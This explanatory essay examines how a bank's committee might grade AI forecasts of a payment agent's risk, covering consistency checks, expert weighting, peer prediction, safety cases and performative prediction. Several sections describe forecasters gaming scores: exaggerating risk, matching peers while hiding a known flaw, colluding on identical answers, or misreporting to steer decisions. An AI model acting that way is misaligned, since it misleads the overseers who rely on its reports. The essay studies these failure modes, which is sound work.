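Suppose the forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that someone will send the agent a fraudulent invoice for more than 10,000 dollars during the 90 days. Asked separately, it gives a 30 per cent chance that the agent will pay such an invoice without approval if one arrives. These estimates imply a 6 per cent chance of a bad payment from fraud alone, but the forecaster gave 3 per cent to bad payments of every kind. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The 3 per cent may still be right, because the forecaster may have overestimated the chance of fraud.

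Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested two early language models this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
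| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' theorem | 69% | 59% |

The third check used quantities such as the 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. The last row looks worse partly because of how the researchers scored it. In the first two rows, a violation counts as strong if the gap is more than 20 percentage points. The Bayes score in the last row is the square root of a gap, so a gap of 4 points is enough to count as strong. Random variation in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

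Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks with a common unit, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent answers. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Vovk uses the expression in brackets to measure disagreement between two forecasters, but here both forecasts come from the same forecaster. A check counts as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a bettor gains when the two answers are 50 and 60 per cent. The formula is stricter for probabilities near zero. A forecaster fails if it puts the chance of a bad payment at 3 per cent and the chance of a clean run at 92 per cent, although those answers add up to only 5 points less than 100.

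OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model since superseded, failed the check on opposites for 58 per cent of questions from forecasting platforms and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles. It did better when one event implied another, failing 27 per cent of those checks on the platform questions and 18 per cent on the news questions.

Consistency is some guide to accuracy. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that most violated the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) also tended to forecast worst. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check on opposites was a much less reliable guide, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the correlation probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

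A vendor can also make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. It became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question also passes several of the checks.

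The bank's two forecasters could also both pass. The first might say that fraud is 10 per cent likely and that the agent would fall for it 30 per cent of the time, while the second puts these figures at 60 and 50 per cent. If fraud is the only way a bad payment can happen, those answers give exactly 3 and 30 per cent. The committee would usefully learn that the forecasters disagree about both how likely fraud is and how often the agent would fall for it, but it wouldn't learn which forecaster is right.

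### How the number moves

The committee can also ask for a new forecast of the same event every week, starting before the deployment. A coherent forecaster cannot expect its probability to rise, because if it expects to give a probability of 5 per cent next week, it should give 5 per cent now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this to work out how much a forecast should move. Square each change and add up the squares until the outcome is known. If the first forecast is p, the expected total is

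p(1 − p)

They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, and the squared changes total 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 per cent and then moves to either 0 or 100, so the squared changes total 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

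The rule holds for any kind of news because p(1 − p) measures the forecaster's remaining uncertainty. The expected square of each change equals the expected drop in that uncertainty, which falls to zero once the outcome is known.

For a forecast of 3 per cent, the expected total is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. Now suppose the weekly forecasts are 3, 40, 5, 45 and 3 per cent:

0.37² + 0.35² + 0.40² + 0.42² ≈ 0.60

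The total is never negative, so if it reached 0.60 more than about 5 per cent of the time, its average would be above 0.029. The forecaster's own probabilities therefore imply at most a 5 per cent chance of movement this large.

A limit specific to this sequence of forecasts is much lower than this one. A forecast of 3 per cent can later reach 40 in at most 3/40 of cases, or 7.5 per cent, because otherwise later forecasts would average more than 3. Similarly, a forecast of 40 per cent can fall to 5 at most 63 per cent of the time, one of 5 can rise to 45 at most 11 per cent of the time, and one of 45 can fall to 3 at most 57 per cent of the time. Multiplying these limits gives a maximum of about 0.3 per cent for the whole sequence. But to use this figure as a test, the committee would have to choose the levels in advance, which the sum of squares doesn't require.

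A failure suggests that the forecaster is overreacting to news or neglecting earlier information. It does not show whether 3 per cent was too high or too low. With a language model, the movement may also come from random variation in the answers. A model that alternates daily between 3 and 6 per cent for 90 days accumulates a total of 0.08, almost three times the expected amount, even with no new information. Using the median of fifty answers would reduce this noise.

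For this purpose, the committee should stop adding to the total before the outcome is known. If a bad payment occurs while the forecast is still 3 per cent, the jump to 100 per cent adds 0.94, and an honest forecaster who was merely surprised would fail the check.

Too little movement is harder to detect. A sensible forecast might decline smoothly from 3 per cent to zero as the days pass without a bad payment, giving a total of only about 0.00001. A forecaster that ignores all news and gives 3 per cent every week also passes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series of forecasts can be rejected for moving too little, although a large collection can.

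They applied the rule to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20 per cent more than they should have, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes. As a rough guide, they recommend testing a collection of forecasts only if its total movement is at least 3. For forecasts that start at 3 per cent, reaching that total takes about 100 questions.

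### Questions with known answers

Engineers and public agencies have long needed expert estimates of things they could not wait to observe, such as the failure of a nuclear plant or the melting of an ice sheet. In the classical model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the organisers know them or will soon learn them. One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The answer was 200, and the best guesses of 48 experts averaged 533 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

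The method works as follows:

1. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.
2. A score for statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if those probabilities were right. A second score rewards narrow ranges.
3. The organisers multiply the scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.
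4. They use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that really interest them.

Experts' performance on the seed questions often varies widely. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

To see whether the weights help, researchers calculate them from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. In Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighted combinations did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49. The weighted combinations were somewhat less statistically accurate on the test questions but gave narrower ranges. When the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel,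 the shuffled experts differed from one another far less than the real ones, so the real differences were not just luck.

The method's inventor took part in all this work, and other researchers have been less impressed. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and found that the weights helped in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replies that this test is biased, because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly.

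The bank could write seed questions from its own files, which no AI model should have seen in training. For example, it could ask how many of last year's invoices came from suppliers that had recently changed their account details. But a handful is not enough. Cooke imagines an overconfident expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time. With five seed questions, this expert has a 24 per cent chance of scoring better on statistical accuracy than a perfectly calibrated expert, and the chance is still 14 per cent with ten.

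The same approach can compare AI models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) finds that Cooke's weights can distinguish between models that are right equally often but give the correct answers very different probabilities. These weights were most useful when models were reliable on some subjects but not others, while equal weights did well when all the models were strong.

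A forecaster that does badly on questions about the bank's invoices probably should not be trusted about the bank's payments. Doing well on them is weaker evidence that it should be trusted, because the cross-validation studies only show that answers to seed questions predict answers to other seed questions. Predicting a new agent's rare failure may be a different sort of problem from estimating how many suppliers moved their accounts.

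### Other forecasters' answers

If no answers are known, the committee can score a forecaster against other forecasters. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one such method, peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards each forecaster for how well their report predicts another forecaster's report.

Suppose half of all payment agents are risky. Two forecasters each read a different test log for the same agent and report whether the log looks worrying. Logs look worrying for 80 per cent of risky agents and 20 per cent of safe ones. If the first log is worrying, the agent is 80 per cent likely to be risky, so the chance that the second log is worrying too is

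0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

If the first log looks fine, the chance is 32 per cent. The committee turns the first forecaster's report into one of these two predictions and scores that prediction against the second forecaster's report using the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster that has seen a worrying log expects a score of about 0.22 if it reports this and 0.35 if it reports that the log looks fine. It therefore expects a better score by reporting honestly, provided the other forecaster is also honest.

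But the forecasters could do even better by both saying "worrying" every time. The prediction would then always be 68 per cent and always be followed by "worrying", giving a score of (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10. They could do this without reading the logs. They would not even have to conspire, because two AI systems with similar training might settle on the same answer independently.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks forecasters to predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is usually to work out the right answer. This no longer holds when a forecaster has information the others lack. A system that has found a serious flaw in the agent may estimate the risk at 30 per cent, but if it predicts that the others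 will miss the flaw and give 3 per cent, it will score best by giving 3 per cent too.

Agreement among forecasters is most reassuring when they could have made different mistakes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The panel had 50 members, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model since superseded. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if its answers were close together. The final forecast gave more weight to members whose answers changed less.

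On 100 questions from Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although this result applies only to that selection of questions. The panel's members tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, so disagreement may be a useful warning of error. The researchers also asked the panel about possible weaknesses in a safety argument. It gave a 67 per cent chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a dangerous system down, with a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points over ten runs. The method's answers are therefore repeatable, but they can still be wrong because fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

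Panels of human experts make a better comparison, but *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that suitable studies are scarce. It looked for studies that published each expert's estimates, preferably with written reasons, and that appeared after the AI models' training data ended. Even if a model's estimates matched the experts' perfectly, that would not show that the experts were right.

### Splitting the failure into parts that repeat

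The 90-day period happens only once, but the agent will process thousands of invoices during it. Suppose it processes 9,000, and each has the same independent chance of leading to a bad payment. A 3 per cent risk over the whole period then means a risk of about 1 in 300,000 per invoice, while the rival's 30 per cent means about 1 in 25,000.

The bank can test rates like these by running a copy of the agent on simulated invoices, with no real money. By the 3/n rule, about 76,000 invoices without a bad payment would be good evidence that the risk is below 30 per cent. Showing that it is below 3 per cent would take almost 900,000 such invoices.

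Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method that needs far fewer tests. They estimate the probability that a model will misbehave in response to each query, rather than just recording whether it does. They can do this by running the same query many times, for example, so even queries that usually get safe answers provide information. They then take the ten riskiest queries, compare each one's probability with the share of queries at least as risky, and fit a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale. Extending the line predicts how risky the worst query will be among many more queries than they tested.

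In one comparison, researchers used 900 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of tests, the predictions were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten may be accurate enough for a developer looking for dangerous queries, but not for the bank, which needs to distinguish a 3 per cent probability from a 30 per cent one.

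The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools the agent will send more like it. Nearly a million harmless test invoices would reveal very little about this risk, so the bank should also test the agent on invoices written by people trying to deceive it.

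### Confidence in the argument

Some parts of the forecast will still depend on judgement, such as whether staff would respond to an alarm. Engineers in dangerous industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues studied part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The claim was that if the model enabled a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depended on seven components, including detection within one day and managers following the emergency plan.

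If all seven components must hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. The bank would need about 99.6 per cent confidence in each component of a similar argument to be 97 per cent confident of a clean run. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events.

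Multiplying can also be too pessimistic. A more careful argument with more steps may get a lower total because it has more places to record a doubt. Some safeguards also back each other up, so one can fail without causing a bad payment. The total is therefore more useful for finding the weakest steps than as a probability.

Barrett and colleagues recommend asking people outside the developer to look for those steps, since the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. They mention outside reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they got through tests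 without crashing. For the bank, that means asking how the developer designed the payment controls as well as how the agent performed in tests.

The committee should also allow for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident in the reasoning behind the 3 per cent, and thinks the risk would be 30 per cent if that reasoning failed. The overall risk is then

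0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 per cent

This matters even more for very small risks. An argument might put a risk at 1 in 100,000 but have a 1 per cent chance of being unsound. If the risk would be 1 in 100 in that case, the overall risk is about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

### The space shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 Challenger disaster, criticised this figure in an appendix to its report. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

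Before the accident, the flight record could not have shown whether the managers' or the engineers' figure was right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which is compatible with any risk up to about 12 per cent per flight. That record even favoured the managers' figure, by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

The reasons behind the managers' figure were much easier to criticise. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only after eroding by a full radius, so officials described a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong and not a measure of the remaining margin. Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets also provided a useful reference class, since 121 of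 nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with special care engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

Feynman wrote this after the accident, and hindsight may have made the faults look more obvious. But the erosion and the rocket failures were on record before Challenger's last flight. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

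The bank's test logs could contain something similar. Suppose they show that the agent tried to make three unapproved payments and a control blocked each one. The forecaster might reasonably cite this as some evidence that the control works. But if the designers expected the agent never to attempt such a payment, the committee should find out why it did before accepting the forecast of 3 per cent.

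If the forecaster is an AI, the committee also needs to check whether the reasons the AI gives affect its forecast. The committee can remove the three blocked payments from the file, or change them to thirty, and ask for the forecast again. If the forecast is still 3 per cent, the AI's explanation of those payments probably had little to do with it.

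## What if acting on the forecast hides or changes the outcome?

The committee's decision affects what anyone can learn afterwards. If it refuses the deployment because the forecast risk is too high, nobody will find out whether the agent would have made a bad payment. If it goes ahead with extra precautions, they may prevent the failure the forecaster warned about.

### Refused proposals leave no outcome

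Suppose a banking group approves deployments only if the forecast risk is below 5 per cent, and considers 100 proposals.

| Decision | Proposals | Average forecast | Failures expected | Failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 3% | 2.4 | 2 |
| Refused | 20 | 30% | 6 | unknown |

The first row is fairly good evidence that the low forecasts were not far too low. If the approved deployments had each carried a 10 per cent risk, two or fewer failures would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. But the record doesn't show how many of the 20 refused proposals would have failed. The forecaster may have picked out the dangerous ones, or it may have led the group to refuse 20 useful systems that would not have failed.

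Underestimates of risk are therefore much easier to discover than overestimates. If the forecaster gives 3 per cent to proposals with a 30 per cent risk, the group approves them and soon sees failures. If it gives 30 per cent to proposals with a 3 per cent risk, the group refuses them and never learns of the error. An overseer who corrects only visible mistakes will tend to push the forecasts upwards. A forecaster can also avoid visible mistakes by giving a high number whenever it is unsure.

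### What "if the bank deploys" assumes

The 3 per cent forecast is conditional on the bank deploying, so it is void if the bank doesn't, just as a prediction market refunds conditional bets when their condition isn't met. Even if the bank does deploy, 3 per cent may not be the probability the committee needs.

Suppose half of all payment agents have a hidden flaw. The risk of a bad payment is 41 per cent with the flaw and 1 per cent without it. The bank's own security test passes 95 per cent of sound agents and 5 per cent of flawed ones, and the bank deploys only agents that pass. A forecaster who knows this policy, but not the result of the test, can work out that a deployed agent is 95 per cent likely to be sound:

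0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 41 = 3 per cent

This forecast is correct, but if the committee is so reassured by it that they skip the test, the risk is 21 per cent. Statisticians write the forecast probability as P(bad | deploy) and the 21 per cent as P(bad | do(deploy)), where "do" means that the bank deploys regardless of its usual reasons for deciding.

The difference can also make a sensible action look dangerous. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5 gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI disaster costing over a billion dollars if the United States legislated a pause in advanced AI training before the end of 2026, and an 8 per cent chance if it did not. The model based the higher figure on a pause being very unlikely unless some shock had already happened, not on a pause causing disasters.

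As a remedy, Alexander describes building a causal forecast from several conditional ones. The bank could ask for the risk if the agent passes the test (3 per cent) and if it fails (39 per cent). Half of all agents pass, so the risk of deploying without the test is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 39 = 21 per cent. This works only if the forecaster considers everything that affects both the decision and the risk. The bank also can't check the 39 per cent, because it never deploys agents that fail.

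Letting the forecasts make the decision does not remove the problem, as the blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one experiment, coin A landed heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B had a 59 per cent chance of being a trick coin that always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. The organiser would toss whichever coin had the higher price when betting closed, and refund bets on the other. Traders knew they would learn a day before the close whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails, so a bet on it would probably either win or be refunded. They priced coin B well above coin A, although A was more likely to land heads.

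The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this bias arises when new information arrives between the forecast and the decision. The bank can avoid most of it by showing the forecaster everything the committee knows and asking for the forecast just before the vote. FutureSearch adds that the decision should be hard to reverse and made by one person, since a forecaster may otherwise start predicting how a committee will behave. The bank has a committee, so it would have to tell the forecaster to treat the decision as already made.

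### Approving some proposals at random

A fully informed forecaster may still want to steer the decision. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary proper scores can reward lying when the decision-maker always follows the forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. Current estimates give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The company pays an expert for improving these estimates. The expert agrees with the estimate for wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one third.

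If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the company's wind estimate was already right. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays the expert for correcting its solar estimate. Nobody checks the false claim about wind because the company didn't choose it.

The remedy from Chen and colleagues is to give every option some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts are, and to divide each score by that chance. If the banking group approves a high-risk proposal one time in ten, its score counts ten times:

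0.1 × (score / 0.1) = score

The forecaster then expects the same total score as if the group had run every proposal, so it has no reason to influence the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students still have to prepare for every question because any of them might be marked.

This lottery would approve about two of the group's 20 refused proposals. If each really has a 30 per cent risk of failure, the weighted number of failures would average 6, which is correct. But about 54 per cent of the time the lottery would produce no failures, and otherwise the estimate would be at least 10.

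The harm is a much bigger problem than the noisy estimate. Just to grade a forecaster, the group would be running deployments that it believed had a 30 per cent chance of sending money to strangers. At 100,000 dollars per failure, the average loss would be 60,000 dollars, which a bank might accept. A hospital could not justify doing the same with an agent that controls drug doses. Lowering the chance of approval doesn't help much, because a lottery that approves one dangerous proposal in a thousand will rarely produce any evidence, and any result it does produce will be given a thousand times the weight.

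The forecasters must also believe that the lottery is real. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes the same problem for loans and construction projects. The group could limit the lottery to borderline proposals, with forecasts of 5 to 8 per cent. That would help it judge whether its threshold is too strict, but would give it no information about the proposals at 30 per cent.

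### Learning without the lottery

The group can learn about refused agents more safely by letting them draft payments while employees make the real ones, and counting the drafts that would have been bad payments. It can also release an agent in stages, such as with a $500 limit per payment in the first month, and ask for a separate forecast at each stage. A patient fraudster may wait until the limit rises, so a first month without bad payments is weak evidence about later months.

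*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasters on an outcome people can observe whatever the decision. The group could have security testers attack all 100 agents, including the ones it refuses, and then score the forecasts of the results. The forecasters would then gain nothing by influencing approvals. However, an agent that withstands the testers' attacks may still fail in use.

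Hudson instead gives each of two forecasters its own score minus its rival's. A forecaster then no longer gains by steering the bank towards a more predictable option, because that makes its rival's task easier too. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then always choose the option it prefers, without a lottery. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which the bank's forecasters don't. The bank also doesn't learn how the proposals it refused would have turned out.

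Simulations can show what would have happened if something had been different. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the game continue. In a later paper of the same name, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved position 1,000 times with different random numbers, so they could compare a forecast with how often the event happened. When given a new fact about a game, the AI models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

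*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with placebos, which are changes to the game Freeciv that should make almost no difference. The models shifted their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. The bank could run the same check by telling its forecaster that the agent's invoices will have a new logo. If the 3 per cent forecast moves much, the committee should not rely on the forecaster to estimate how much a new payment control would help. Good results in Freeciv are weaker evidence, because its computer players follow fixed rules, while fraudsters adapt.

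### When the forecast changes the risk

A forecast can also affect how carefully people run a deployment. Suppose that higher forecasts lead the bank's staff to take more precautions, so that a forecast of p produces a risk of

0.09 − 0.5p

until the risk reaches zero at a forecast of 18 per cent. If the forecaster says there is no risk, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 9 per cent. Only a forecast of 6 per cent matches the risk it produces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

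The expected Brier score, 2p² − 0.68p + 0.09, is lowest at a different forecast, p = 17 per cent.

| Forecast | Resulting risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.5% | 0.071 |
| 6% | 6% | 0.056 |
| 17% | 0.5% | 0.032 |

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. In this example, the forecaster can score better by exaggerating, because doing so makes a clean run almost certain, and such events are easier to predict. The log score has the same fault, though the best forecast under it is about 13 per cent.

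The exaggeration causes problems, even though a risk of 0.5 per cent is better than one of 6 per cent. Precautions cost money, and the committee cannot sensibly compare an inflated forecast with its 5 per cent threshold. Staff may also stop taking warnings of 17 per cent seriously if they notice that these come true once in 200 times.

The Brier score rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are safe. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each produce the risk they state. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts and 0.24 for the 60 per cent forecast. The score therefore gives the forecaster no reason to choose 10 per cent, which would probably save the bank,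 over 90 per cent.

All of this can happen without the AI system intending it. If the bank tries several forecasters and keeps whichever scores best, it may select one that exaggerates.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper score and fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can bring the best report as close to honesty as we like, provided we know a limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes under such a score vary enormously. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67 per cent and a few cents near 50. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee such closeness to honesty.

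Changing how the forecaster learns may be more practical. Suppose it sets each new forecast to the failure rate that followed the last one, without accounting for how the new forecast will change that rate. Starting from 3 per cent, it would move to 7.5, then 5.25, then about 6.4, and eventually settle at 6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. But these methods need many similar cases, and if there are several fixed points, the first forecast can determine which one the forecaster reaches.

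With only one deployment, the committee can ask for the risk under each set of precautions, for instance 9 per cent with none and 0.5 per cent with all. These forecasts no longer depend on how staff react to them, but the bank will see the outcome under only one set of precautions.

### Grading a warning that someone heeded

Suppose the rival gives a 30 per cent chance of a bad payment, the committee then has an employee approve every payment, and nothing goes wrong. This outcome doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because the forecast was for a deployment without the employee, which never took place.

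Hospitals have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, so fewer of them deteriorate than it predicted, and the system appears to overestimate the risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes how retraining on these records could make matters worse. The retrained system might rate such patients as low-risk, even though treatment saved them.

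A forecast can also look accurate because people acted on it badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that doctors sometimes reserve scarce treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. If the others then die for lack of treatment, their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

An auditor can grade heeded warnings more fairly if each forecast names the controls it assumes. Epidemiologists stated their assumptions in a similar way during the pandemic. The *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* checked whether each scenario's assumptions came true and how well calibrated the projections were. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until new variants of the virus appeared. In another project, covering 72 places, actual cases fell within the projected range in only 27, and *Frequent and unpredictable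 changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* found that correct assumptions about later policy were the only statistically significant predictor of success. A forecaster can blame any bad forecast on its assumptions, so the bank should write a settlement rule for them too.

The committee may still learn whether the 30 per cent was reasonable if the precaution takes effect only after the agent attempts a payment. Suppose the employee stops a 40,000-dollar payment to a stranger. If the agent would have acted the same way without the check, this is about as strong evidence for the rival's forecast as a real loss, favouring it by 10 to 1. If a careful employee finds nothing to stop in 90 days, that favours the first forecaster by the usual 1.4 to 1. Taking away the agent's permission to make payments would have kept the bank just as safe, but the committee would have learned nothing about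 either forecast.

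## Who can be held to account for the forecast, and for what?

Suppose the agent does send 40,000 dollars to a stranger, and the bank's board wants to know who is responsible for the 3 per cent forecast. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, define accountability by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. The answers differ for the AI system that produced the number, the developer that vouched for it and the committee that relied on it.

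### The AI system, the developer and the committee

An AI system cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. People can only correct it or stop relying on it, and one bad score is rarely enough reason for either. As Höltgen describes, if forecasts for some kind of event keep turning out too low, we usually raise all our forecasts in similar situations, because we don't know which of the earlier ones were wrong. This correction requires a series of outcomes. A developer that retrains its model after every bad score may only teach it to exaggerate. Retraining also creates a new prediction method, so the old method's good record is weaker evidence that the new one is reliable.

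The developer can answer for what it controls, such as running the method it described, reporting every run and disclosing known faults. The bank could also ask it to insure the forecast. A developer that believes its own 3 per cent expects to pay out 3,000 dollars on average to cover a possible loss of 100,000, so it should offer cover for a little more than that. If it asks for 20,000 dollars, the committee has reason to doubt, before the first payment, that the developer believes its forecast. A low price is less informative, since the developer may be discounting it to win the contract. A claim on the insurance would not prove that the developer was at fault, because a correct forecast of 3 per cent still leads to a payout three times in a hundred.

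The committee answers to the board for relying on the number, but the board may misjudge that decision. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) discusses cases where accountability makes people act worse because the person they answer to is rational but poorly informed. For example, the board may know that careless committees skip safety checks, but not how large the risk was in this case. It will then think better of a committee that orders checks, and the committee may waste money on them to look careful.

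A board can also change its complaint to suit the outcome. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers want opposing political camps to agree on measures of accuracy that keep probabilities separate from value judgements. The bank's board could similarly approve the threshold for ordering checks before it sees any forecast. If it later decides the threshold was too high, its complaint is about its own choice rather than the forecaster.

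### Judging the policy

Höltgen argues that we should justify and evaluate policies rather than single decisions, because the best single decision is only known in hindsight. It would be best to order checks only for the deployments that would otherwise go wrong, but nobody can know in advance which ones those are.

In Höltgen's example, getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day. The best policy is therefore to take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25 per cent. To predict how well this policy will work overall, we need the forecasts to be calibrated separately for the days above 25 per cent and the days below it. A banking group that orders checks above 10 per cent could likewise test its forecasts separately above and below that threshold.

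This is much easier than finding the best set of decisions. With 20 deployments, there are more than a million ways to choose which ones to check, and comparing them all would require perfect predictions.

Judging policies does not remove the difficulty with a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Höltgen quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce's response that our interests should then extend beyond our own fate to "the whole community". A regulator can take that view because it may oversee a thousand banks that follow the same policy, but the view is less helpful to a bank that one loss could ruin.

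### Methods or results

A committee that defends its policy is asking the board to judge its method, which psychologists call process accountability. Under outcome accountability, people answer only for their results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to answer to someone reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said accountability almost always affects decisions, but not always for the better. Sometimes people adopt the views of their audience. Accountability helps more when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. The bank's auditor should therefore announce the review early, without saying which forecast looks more convincing.

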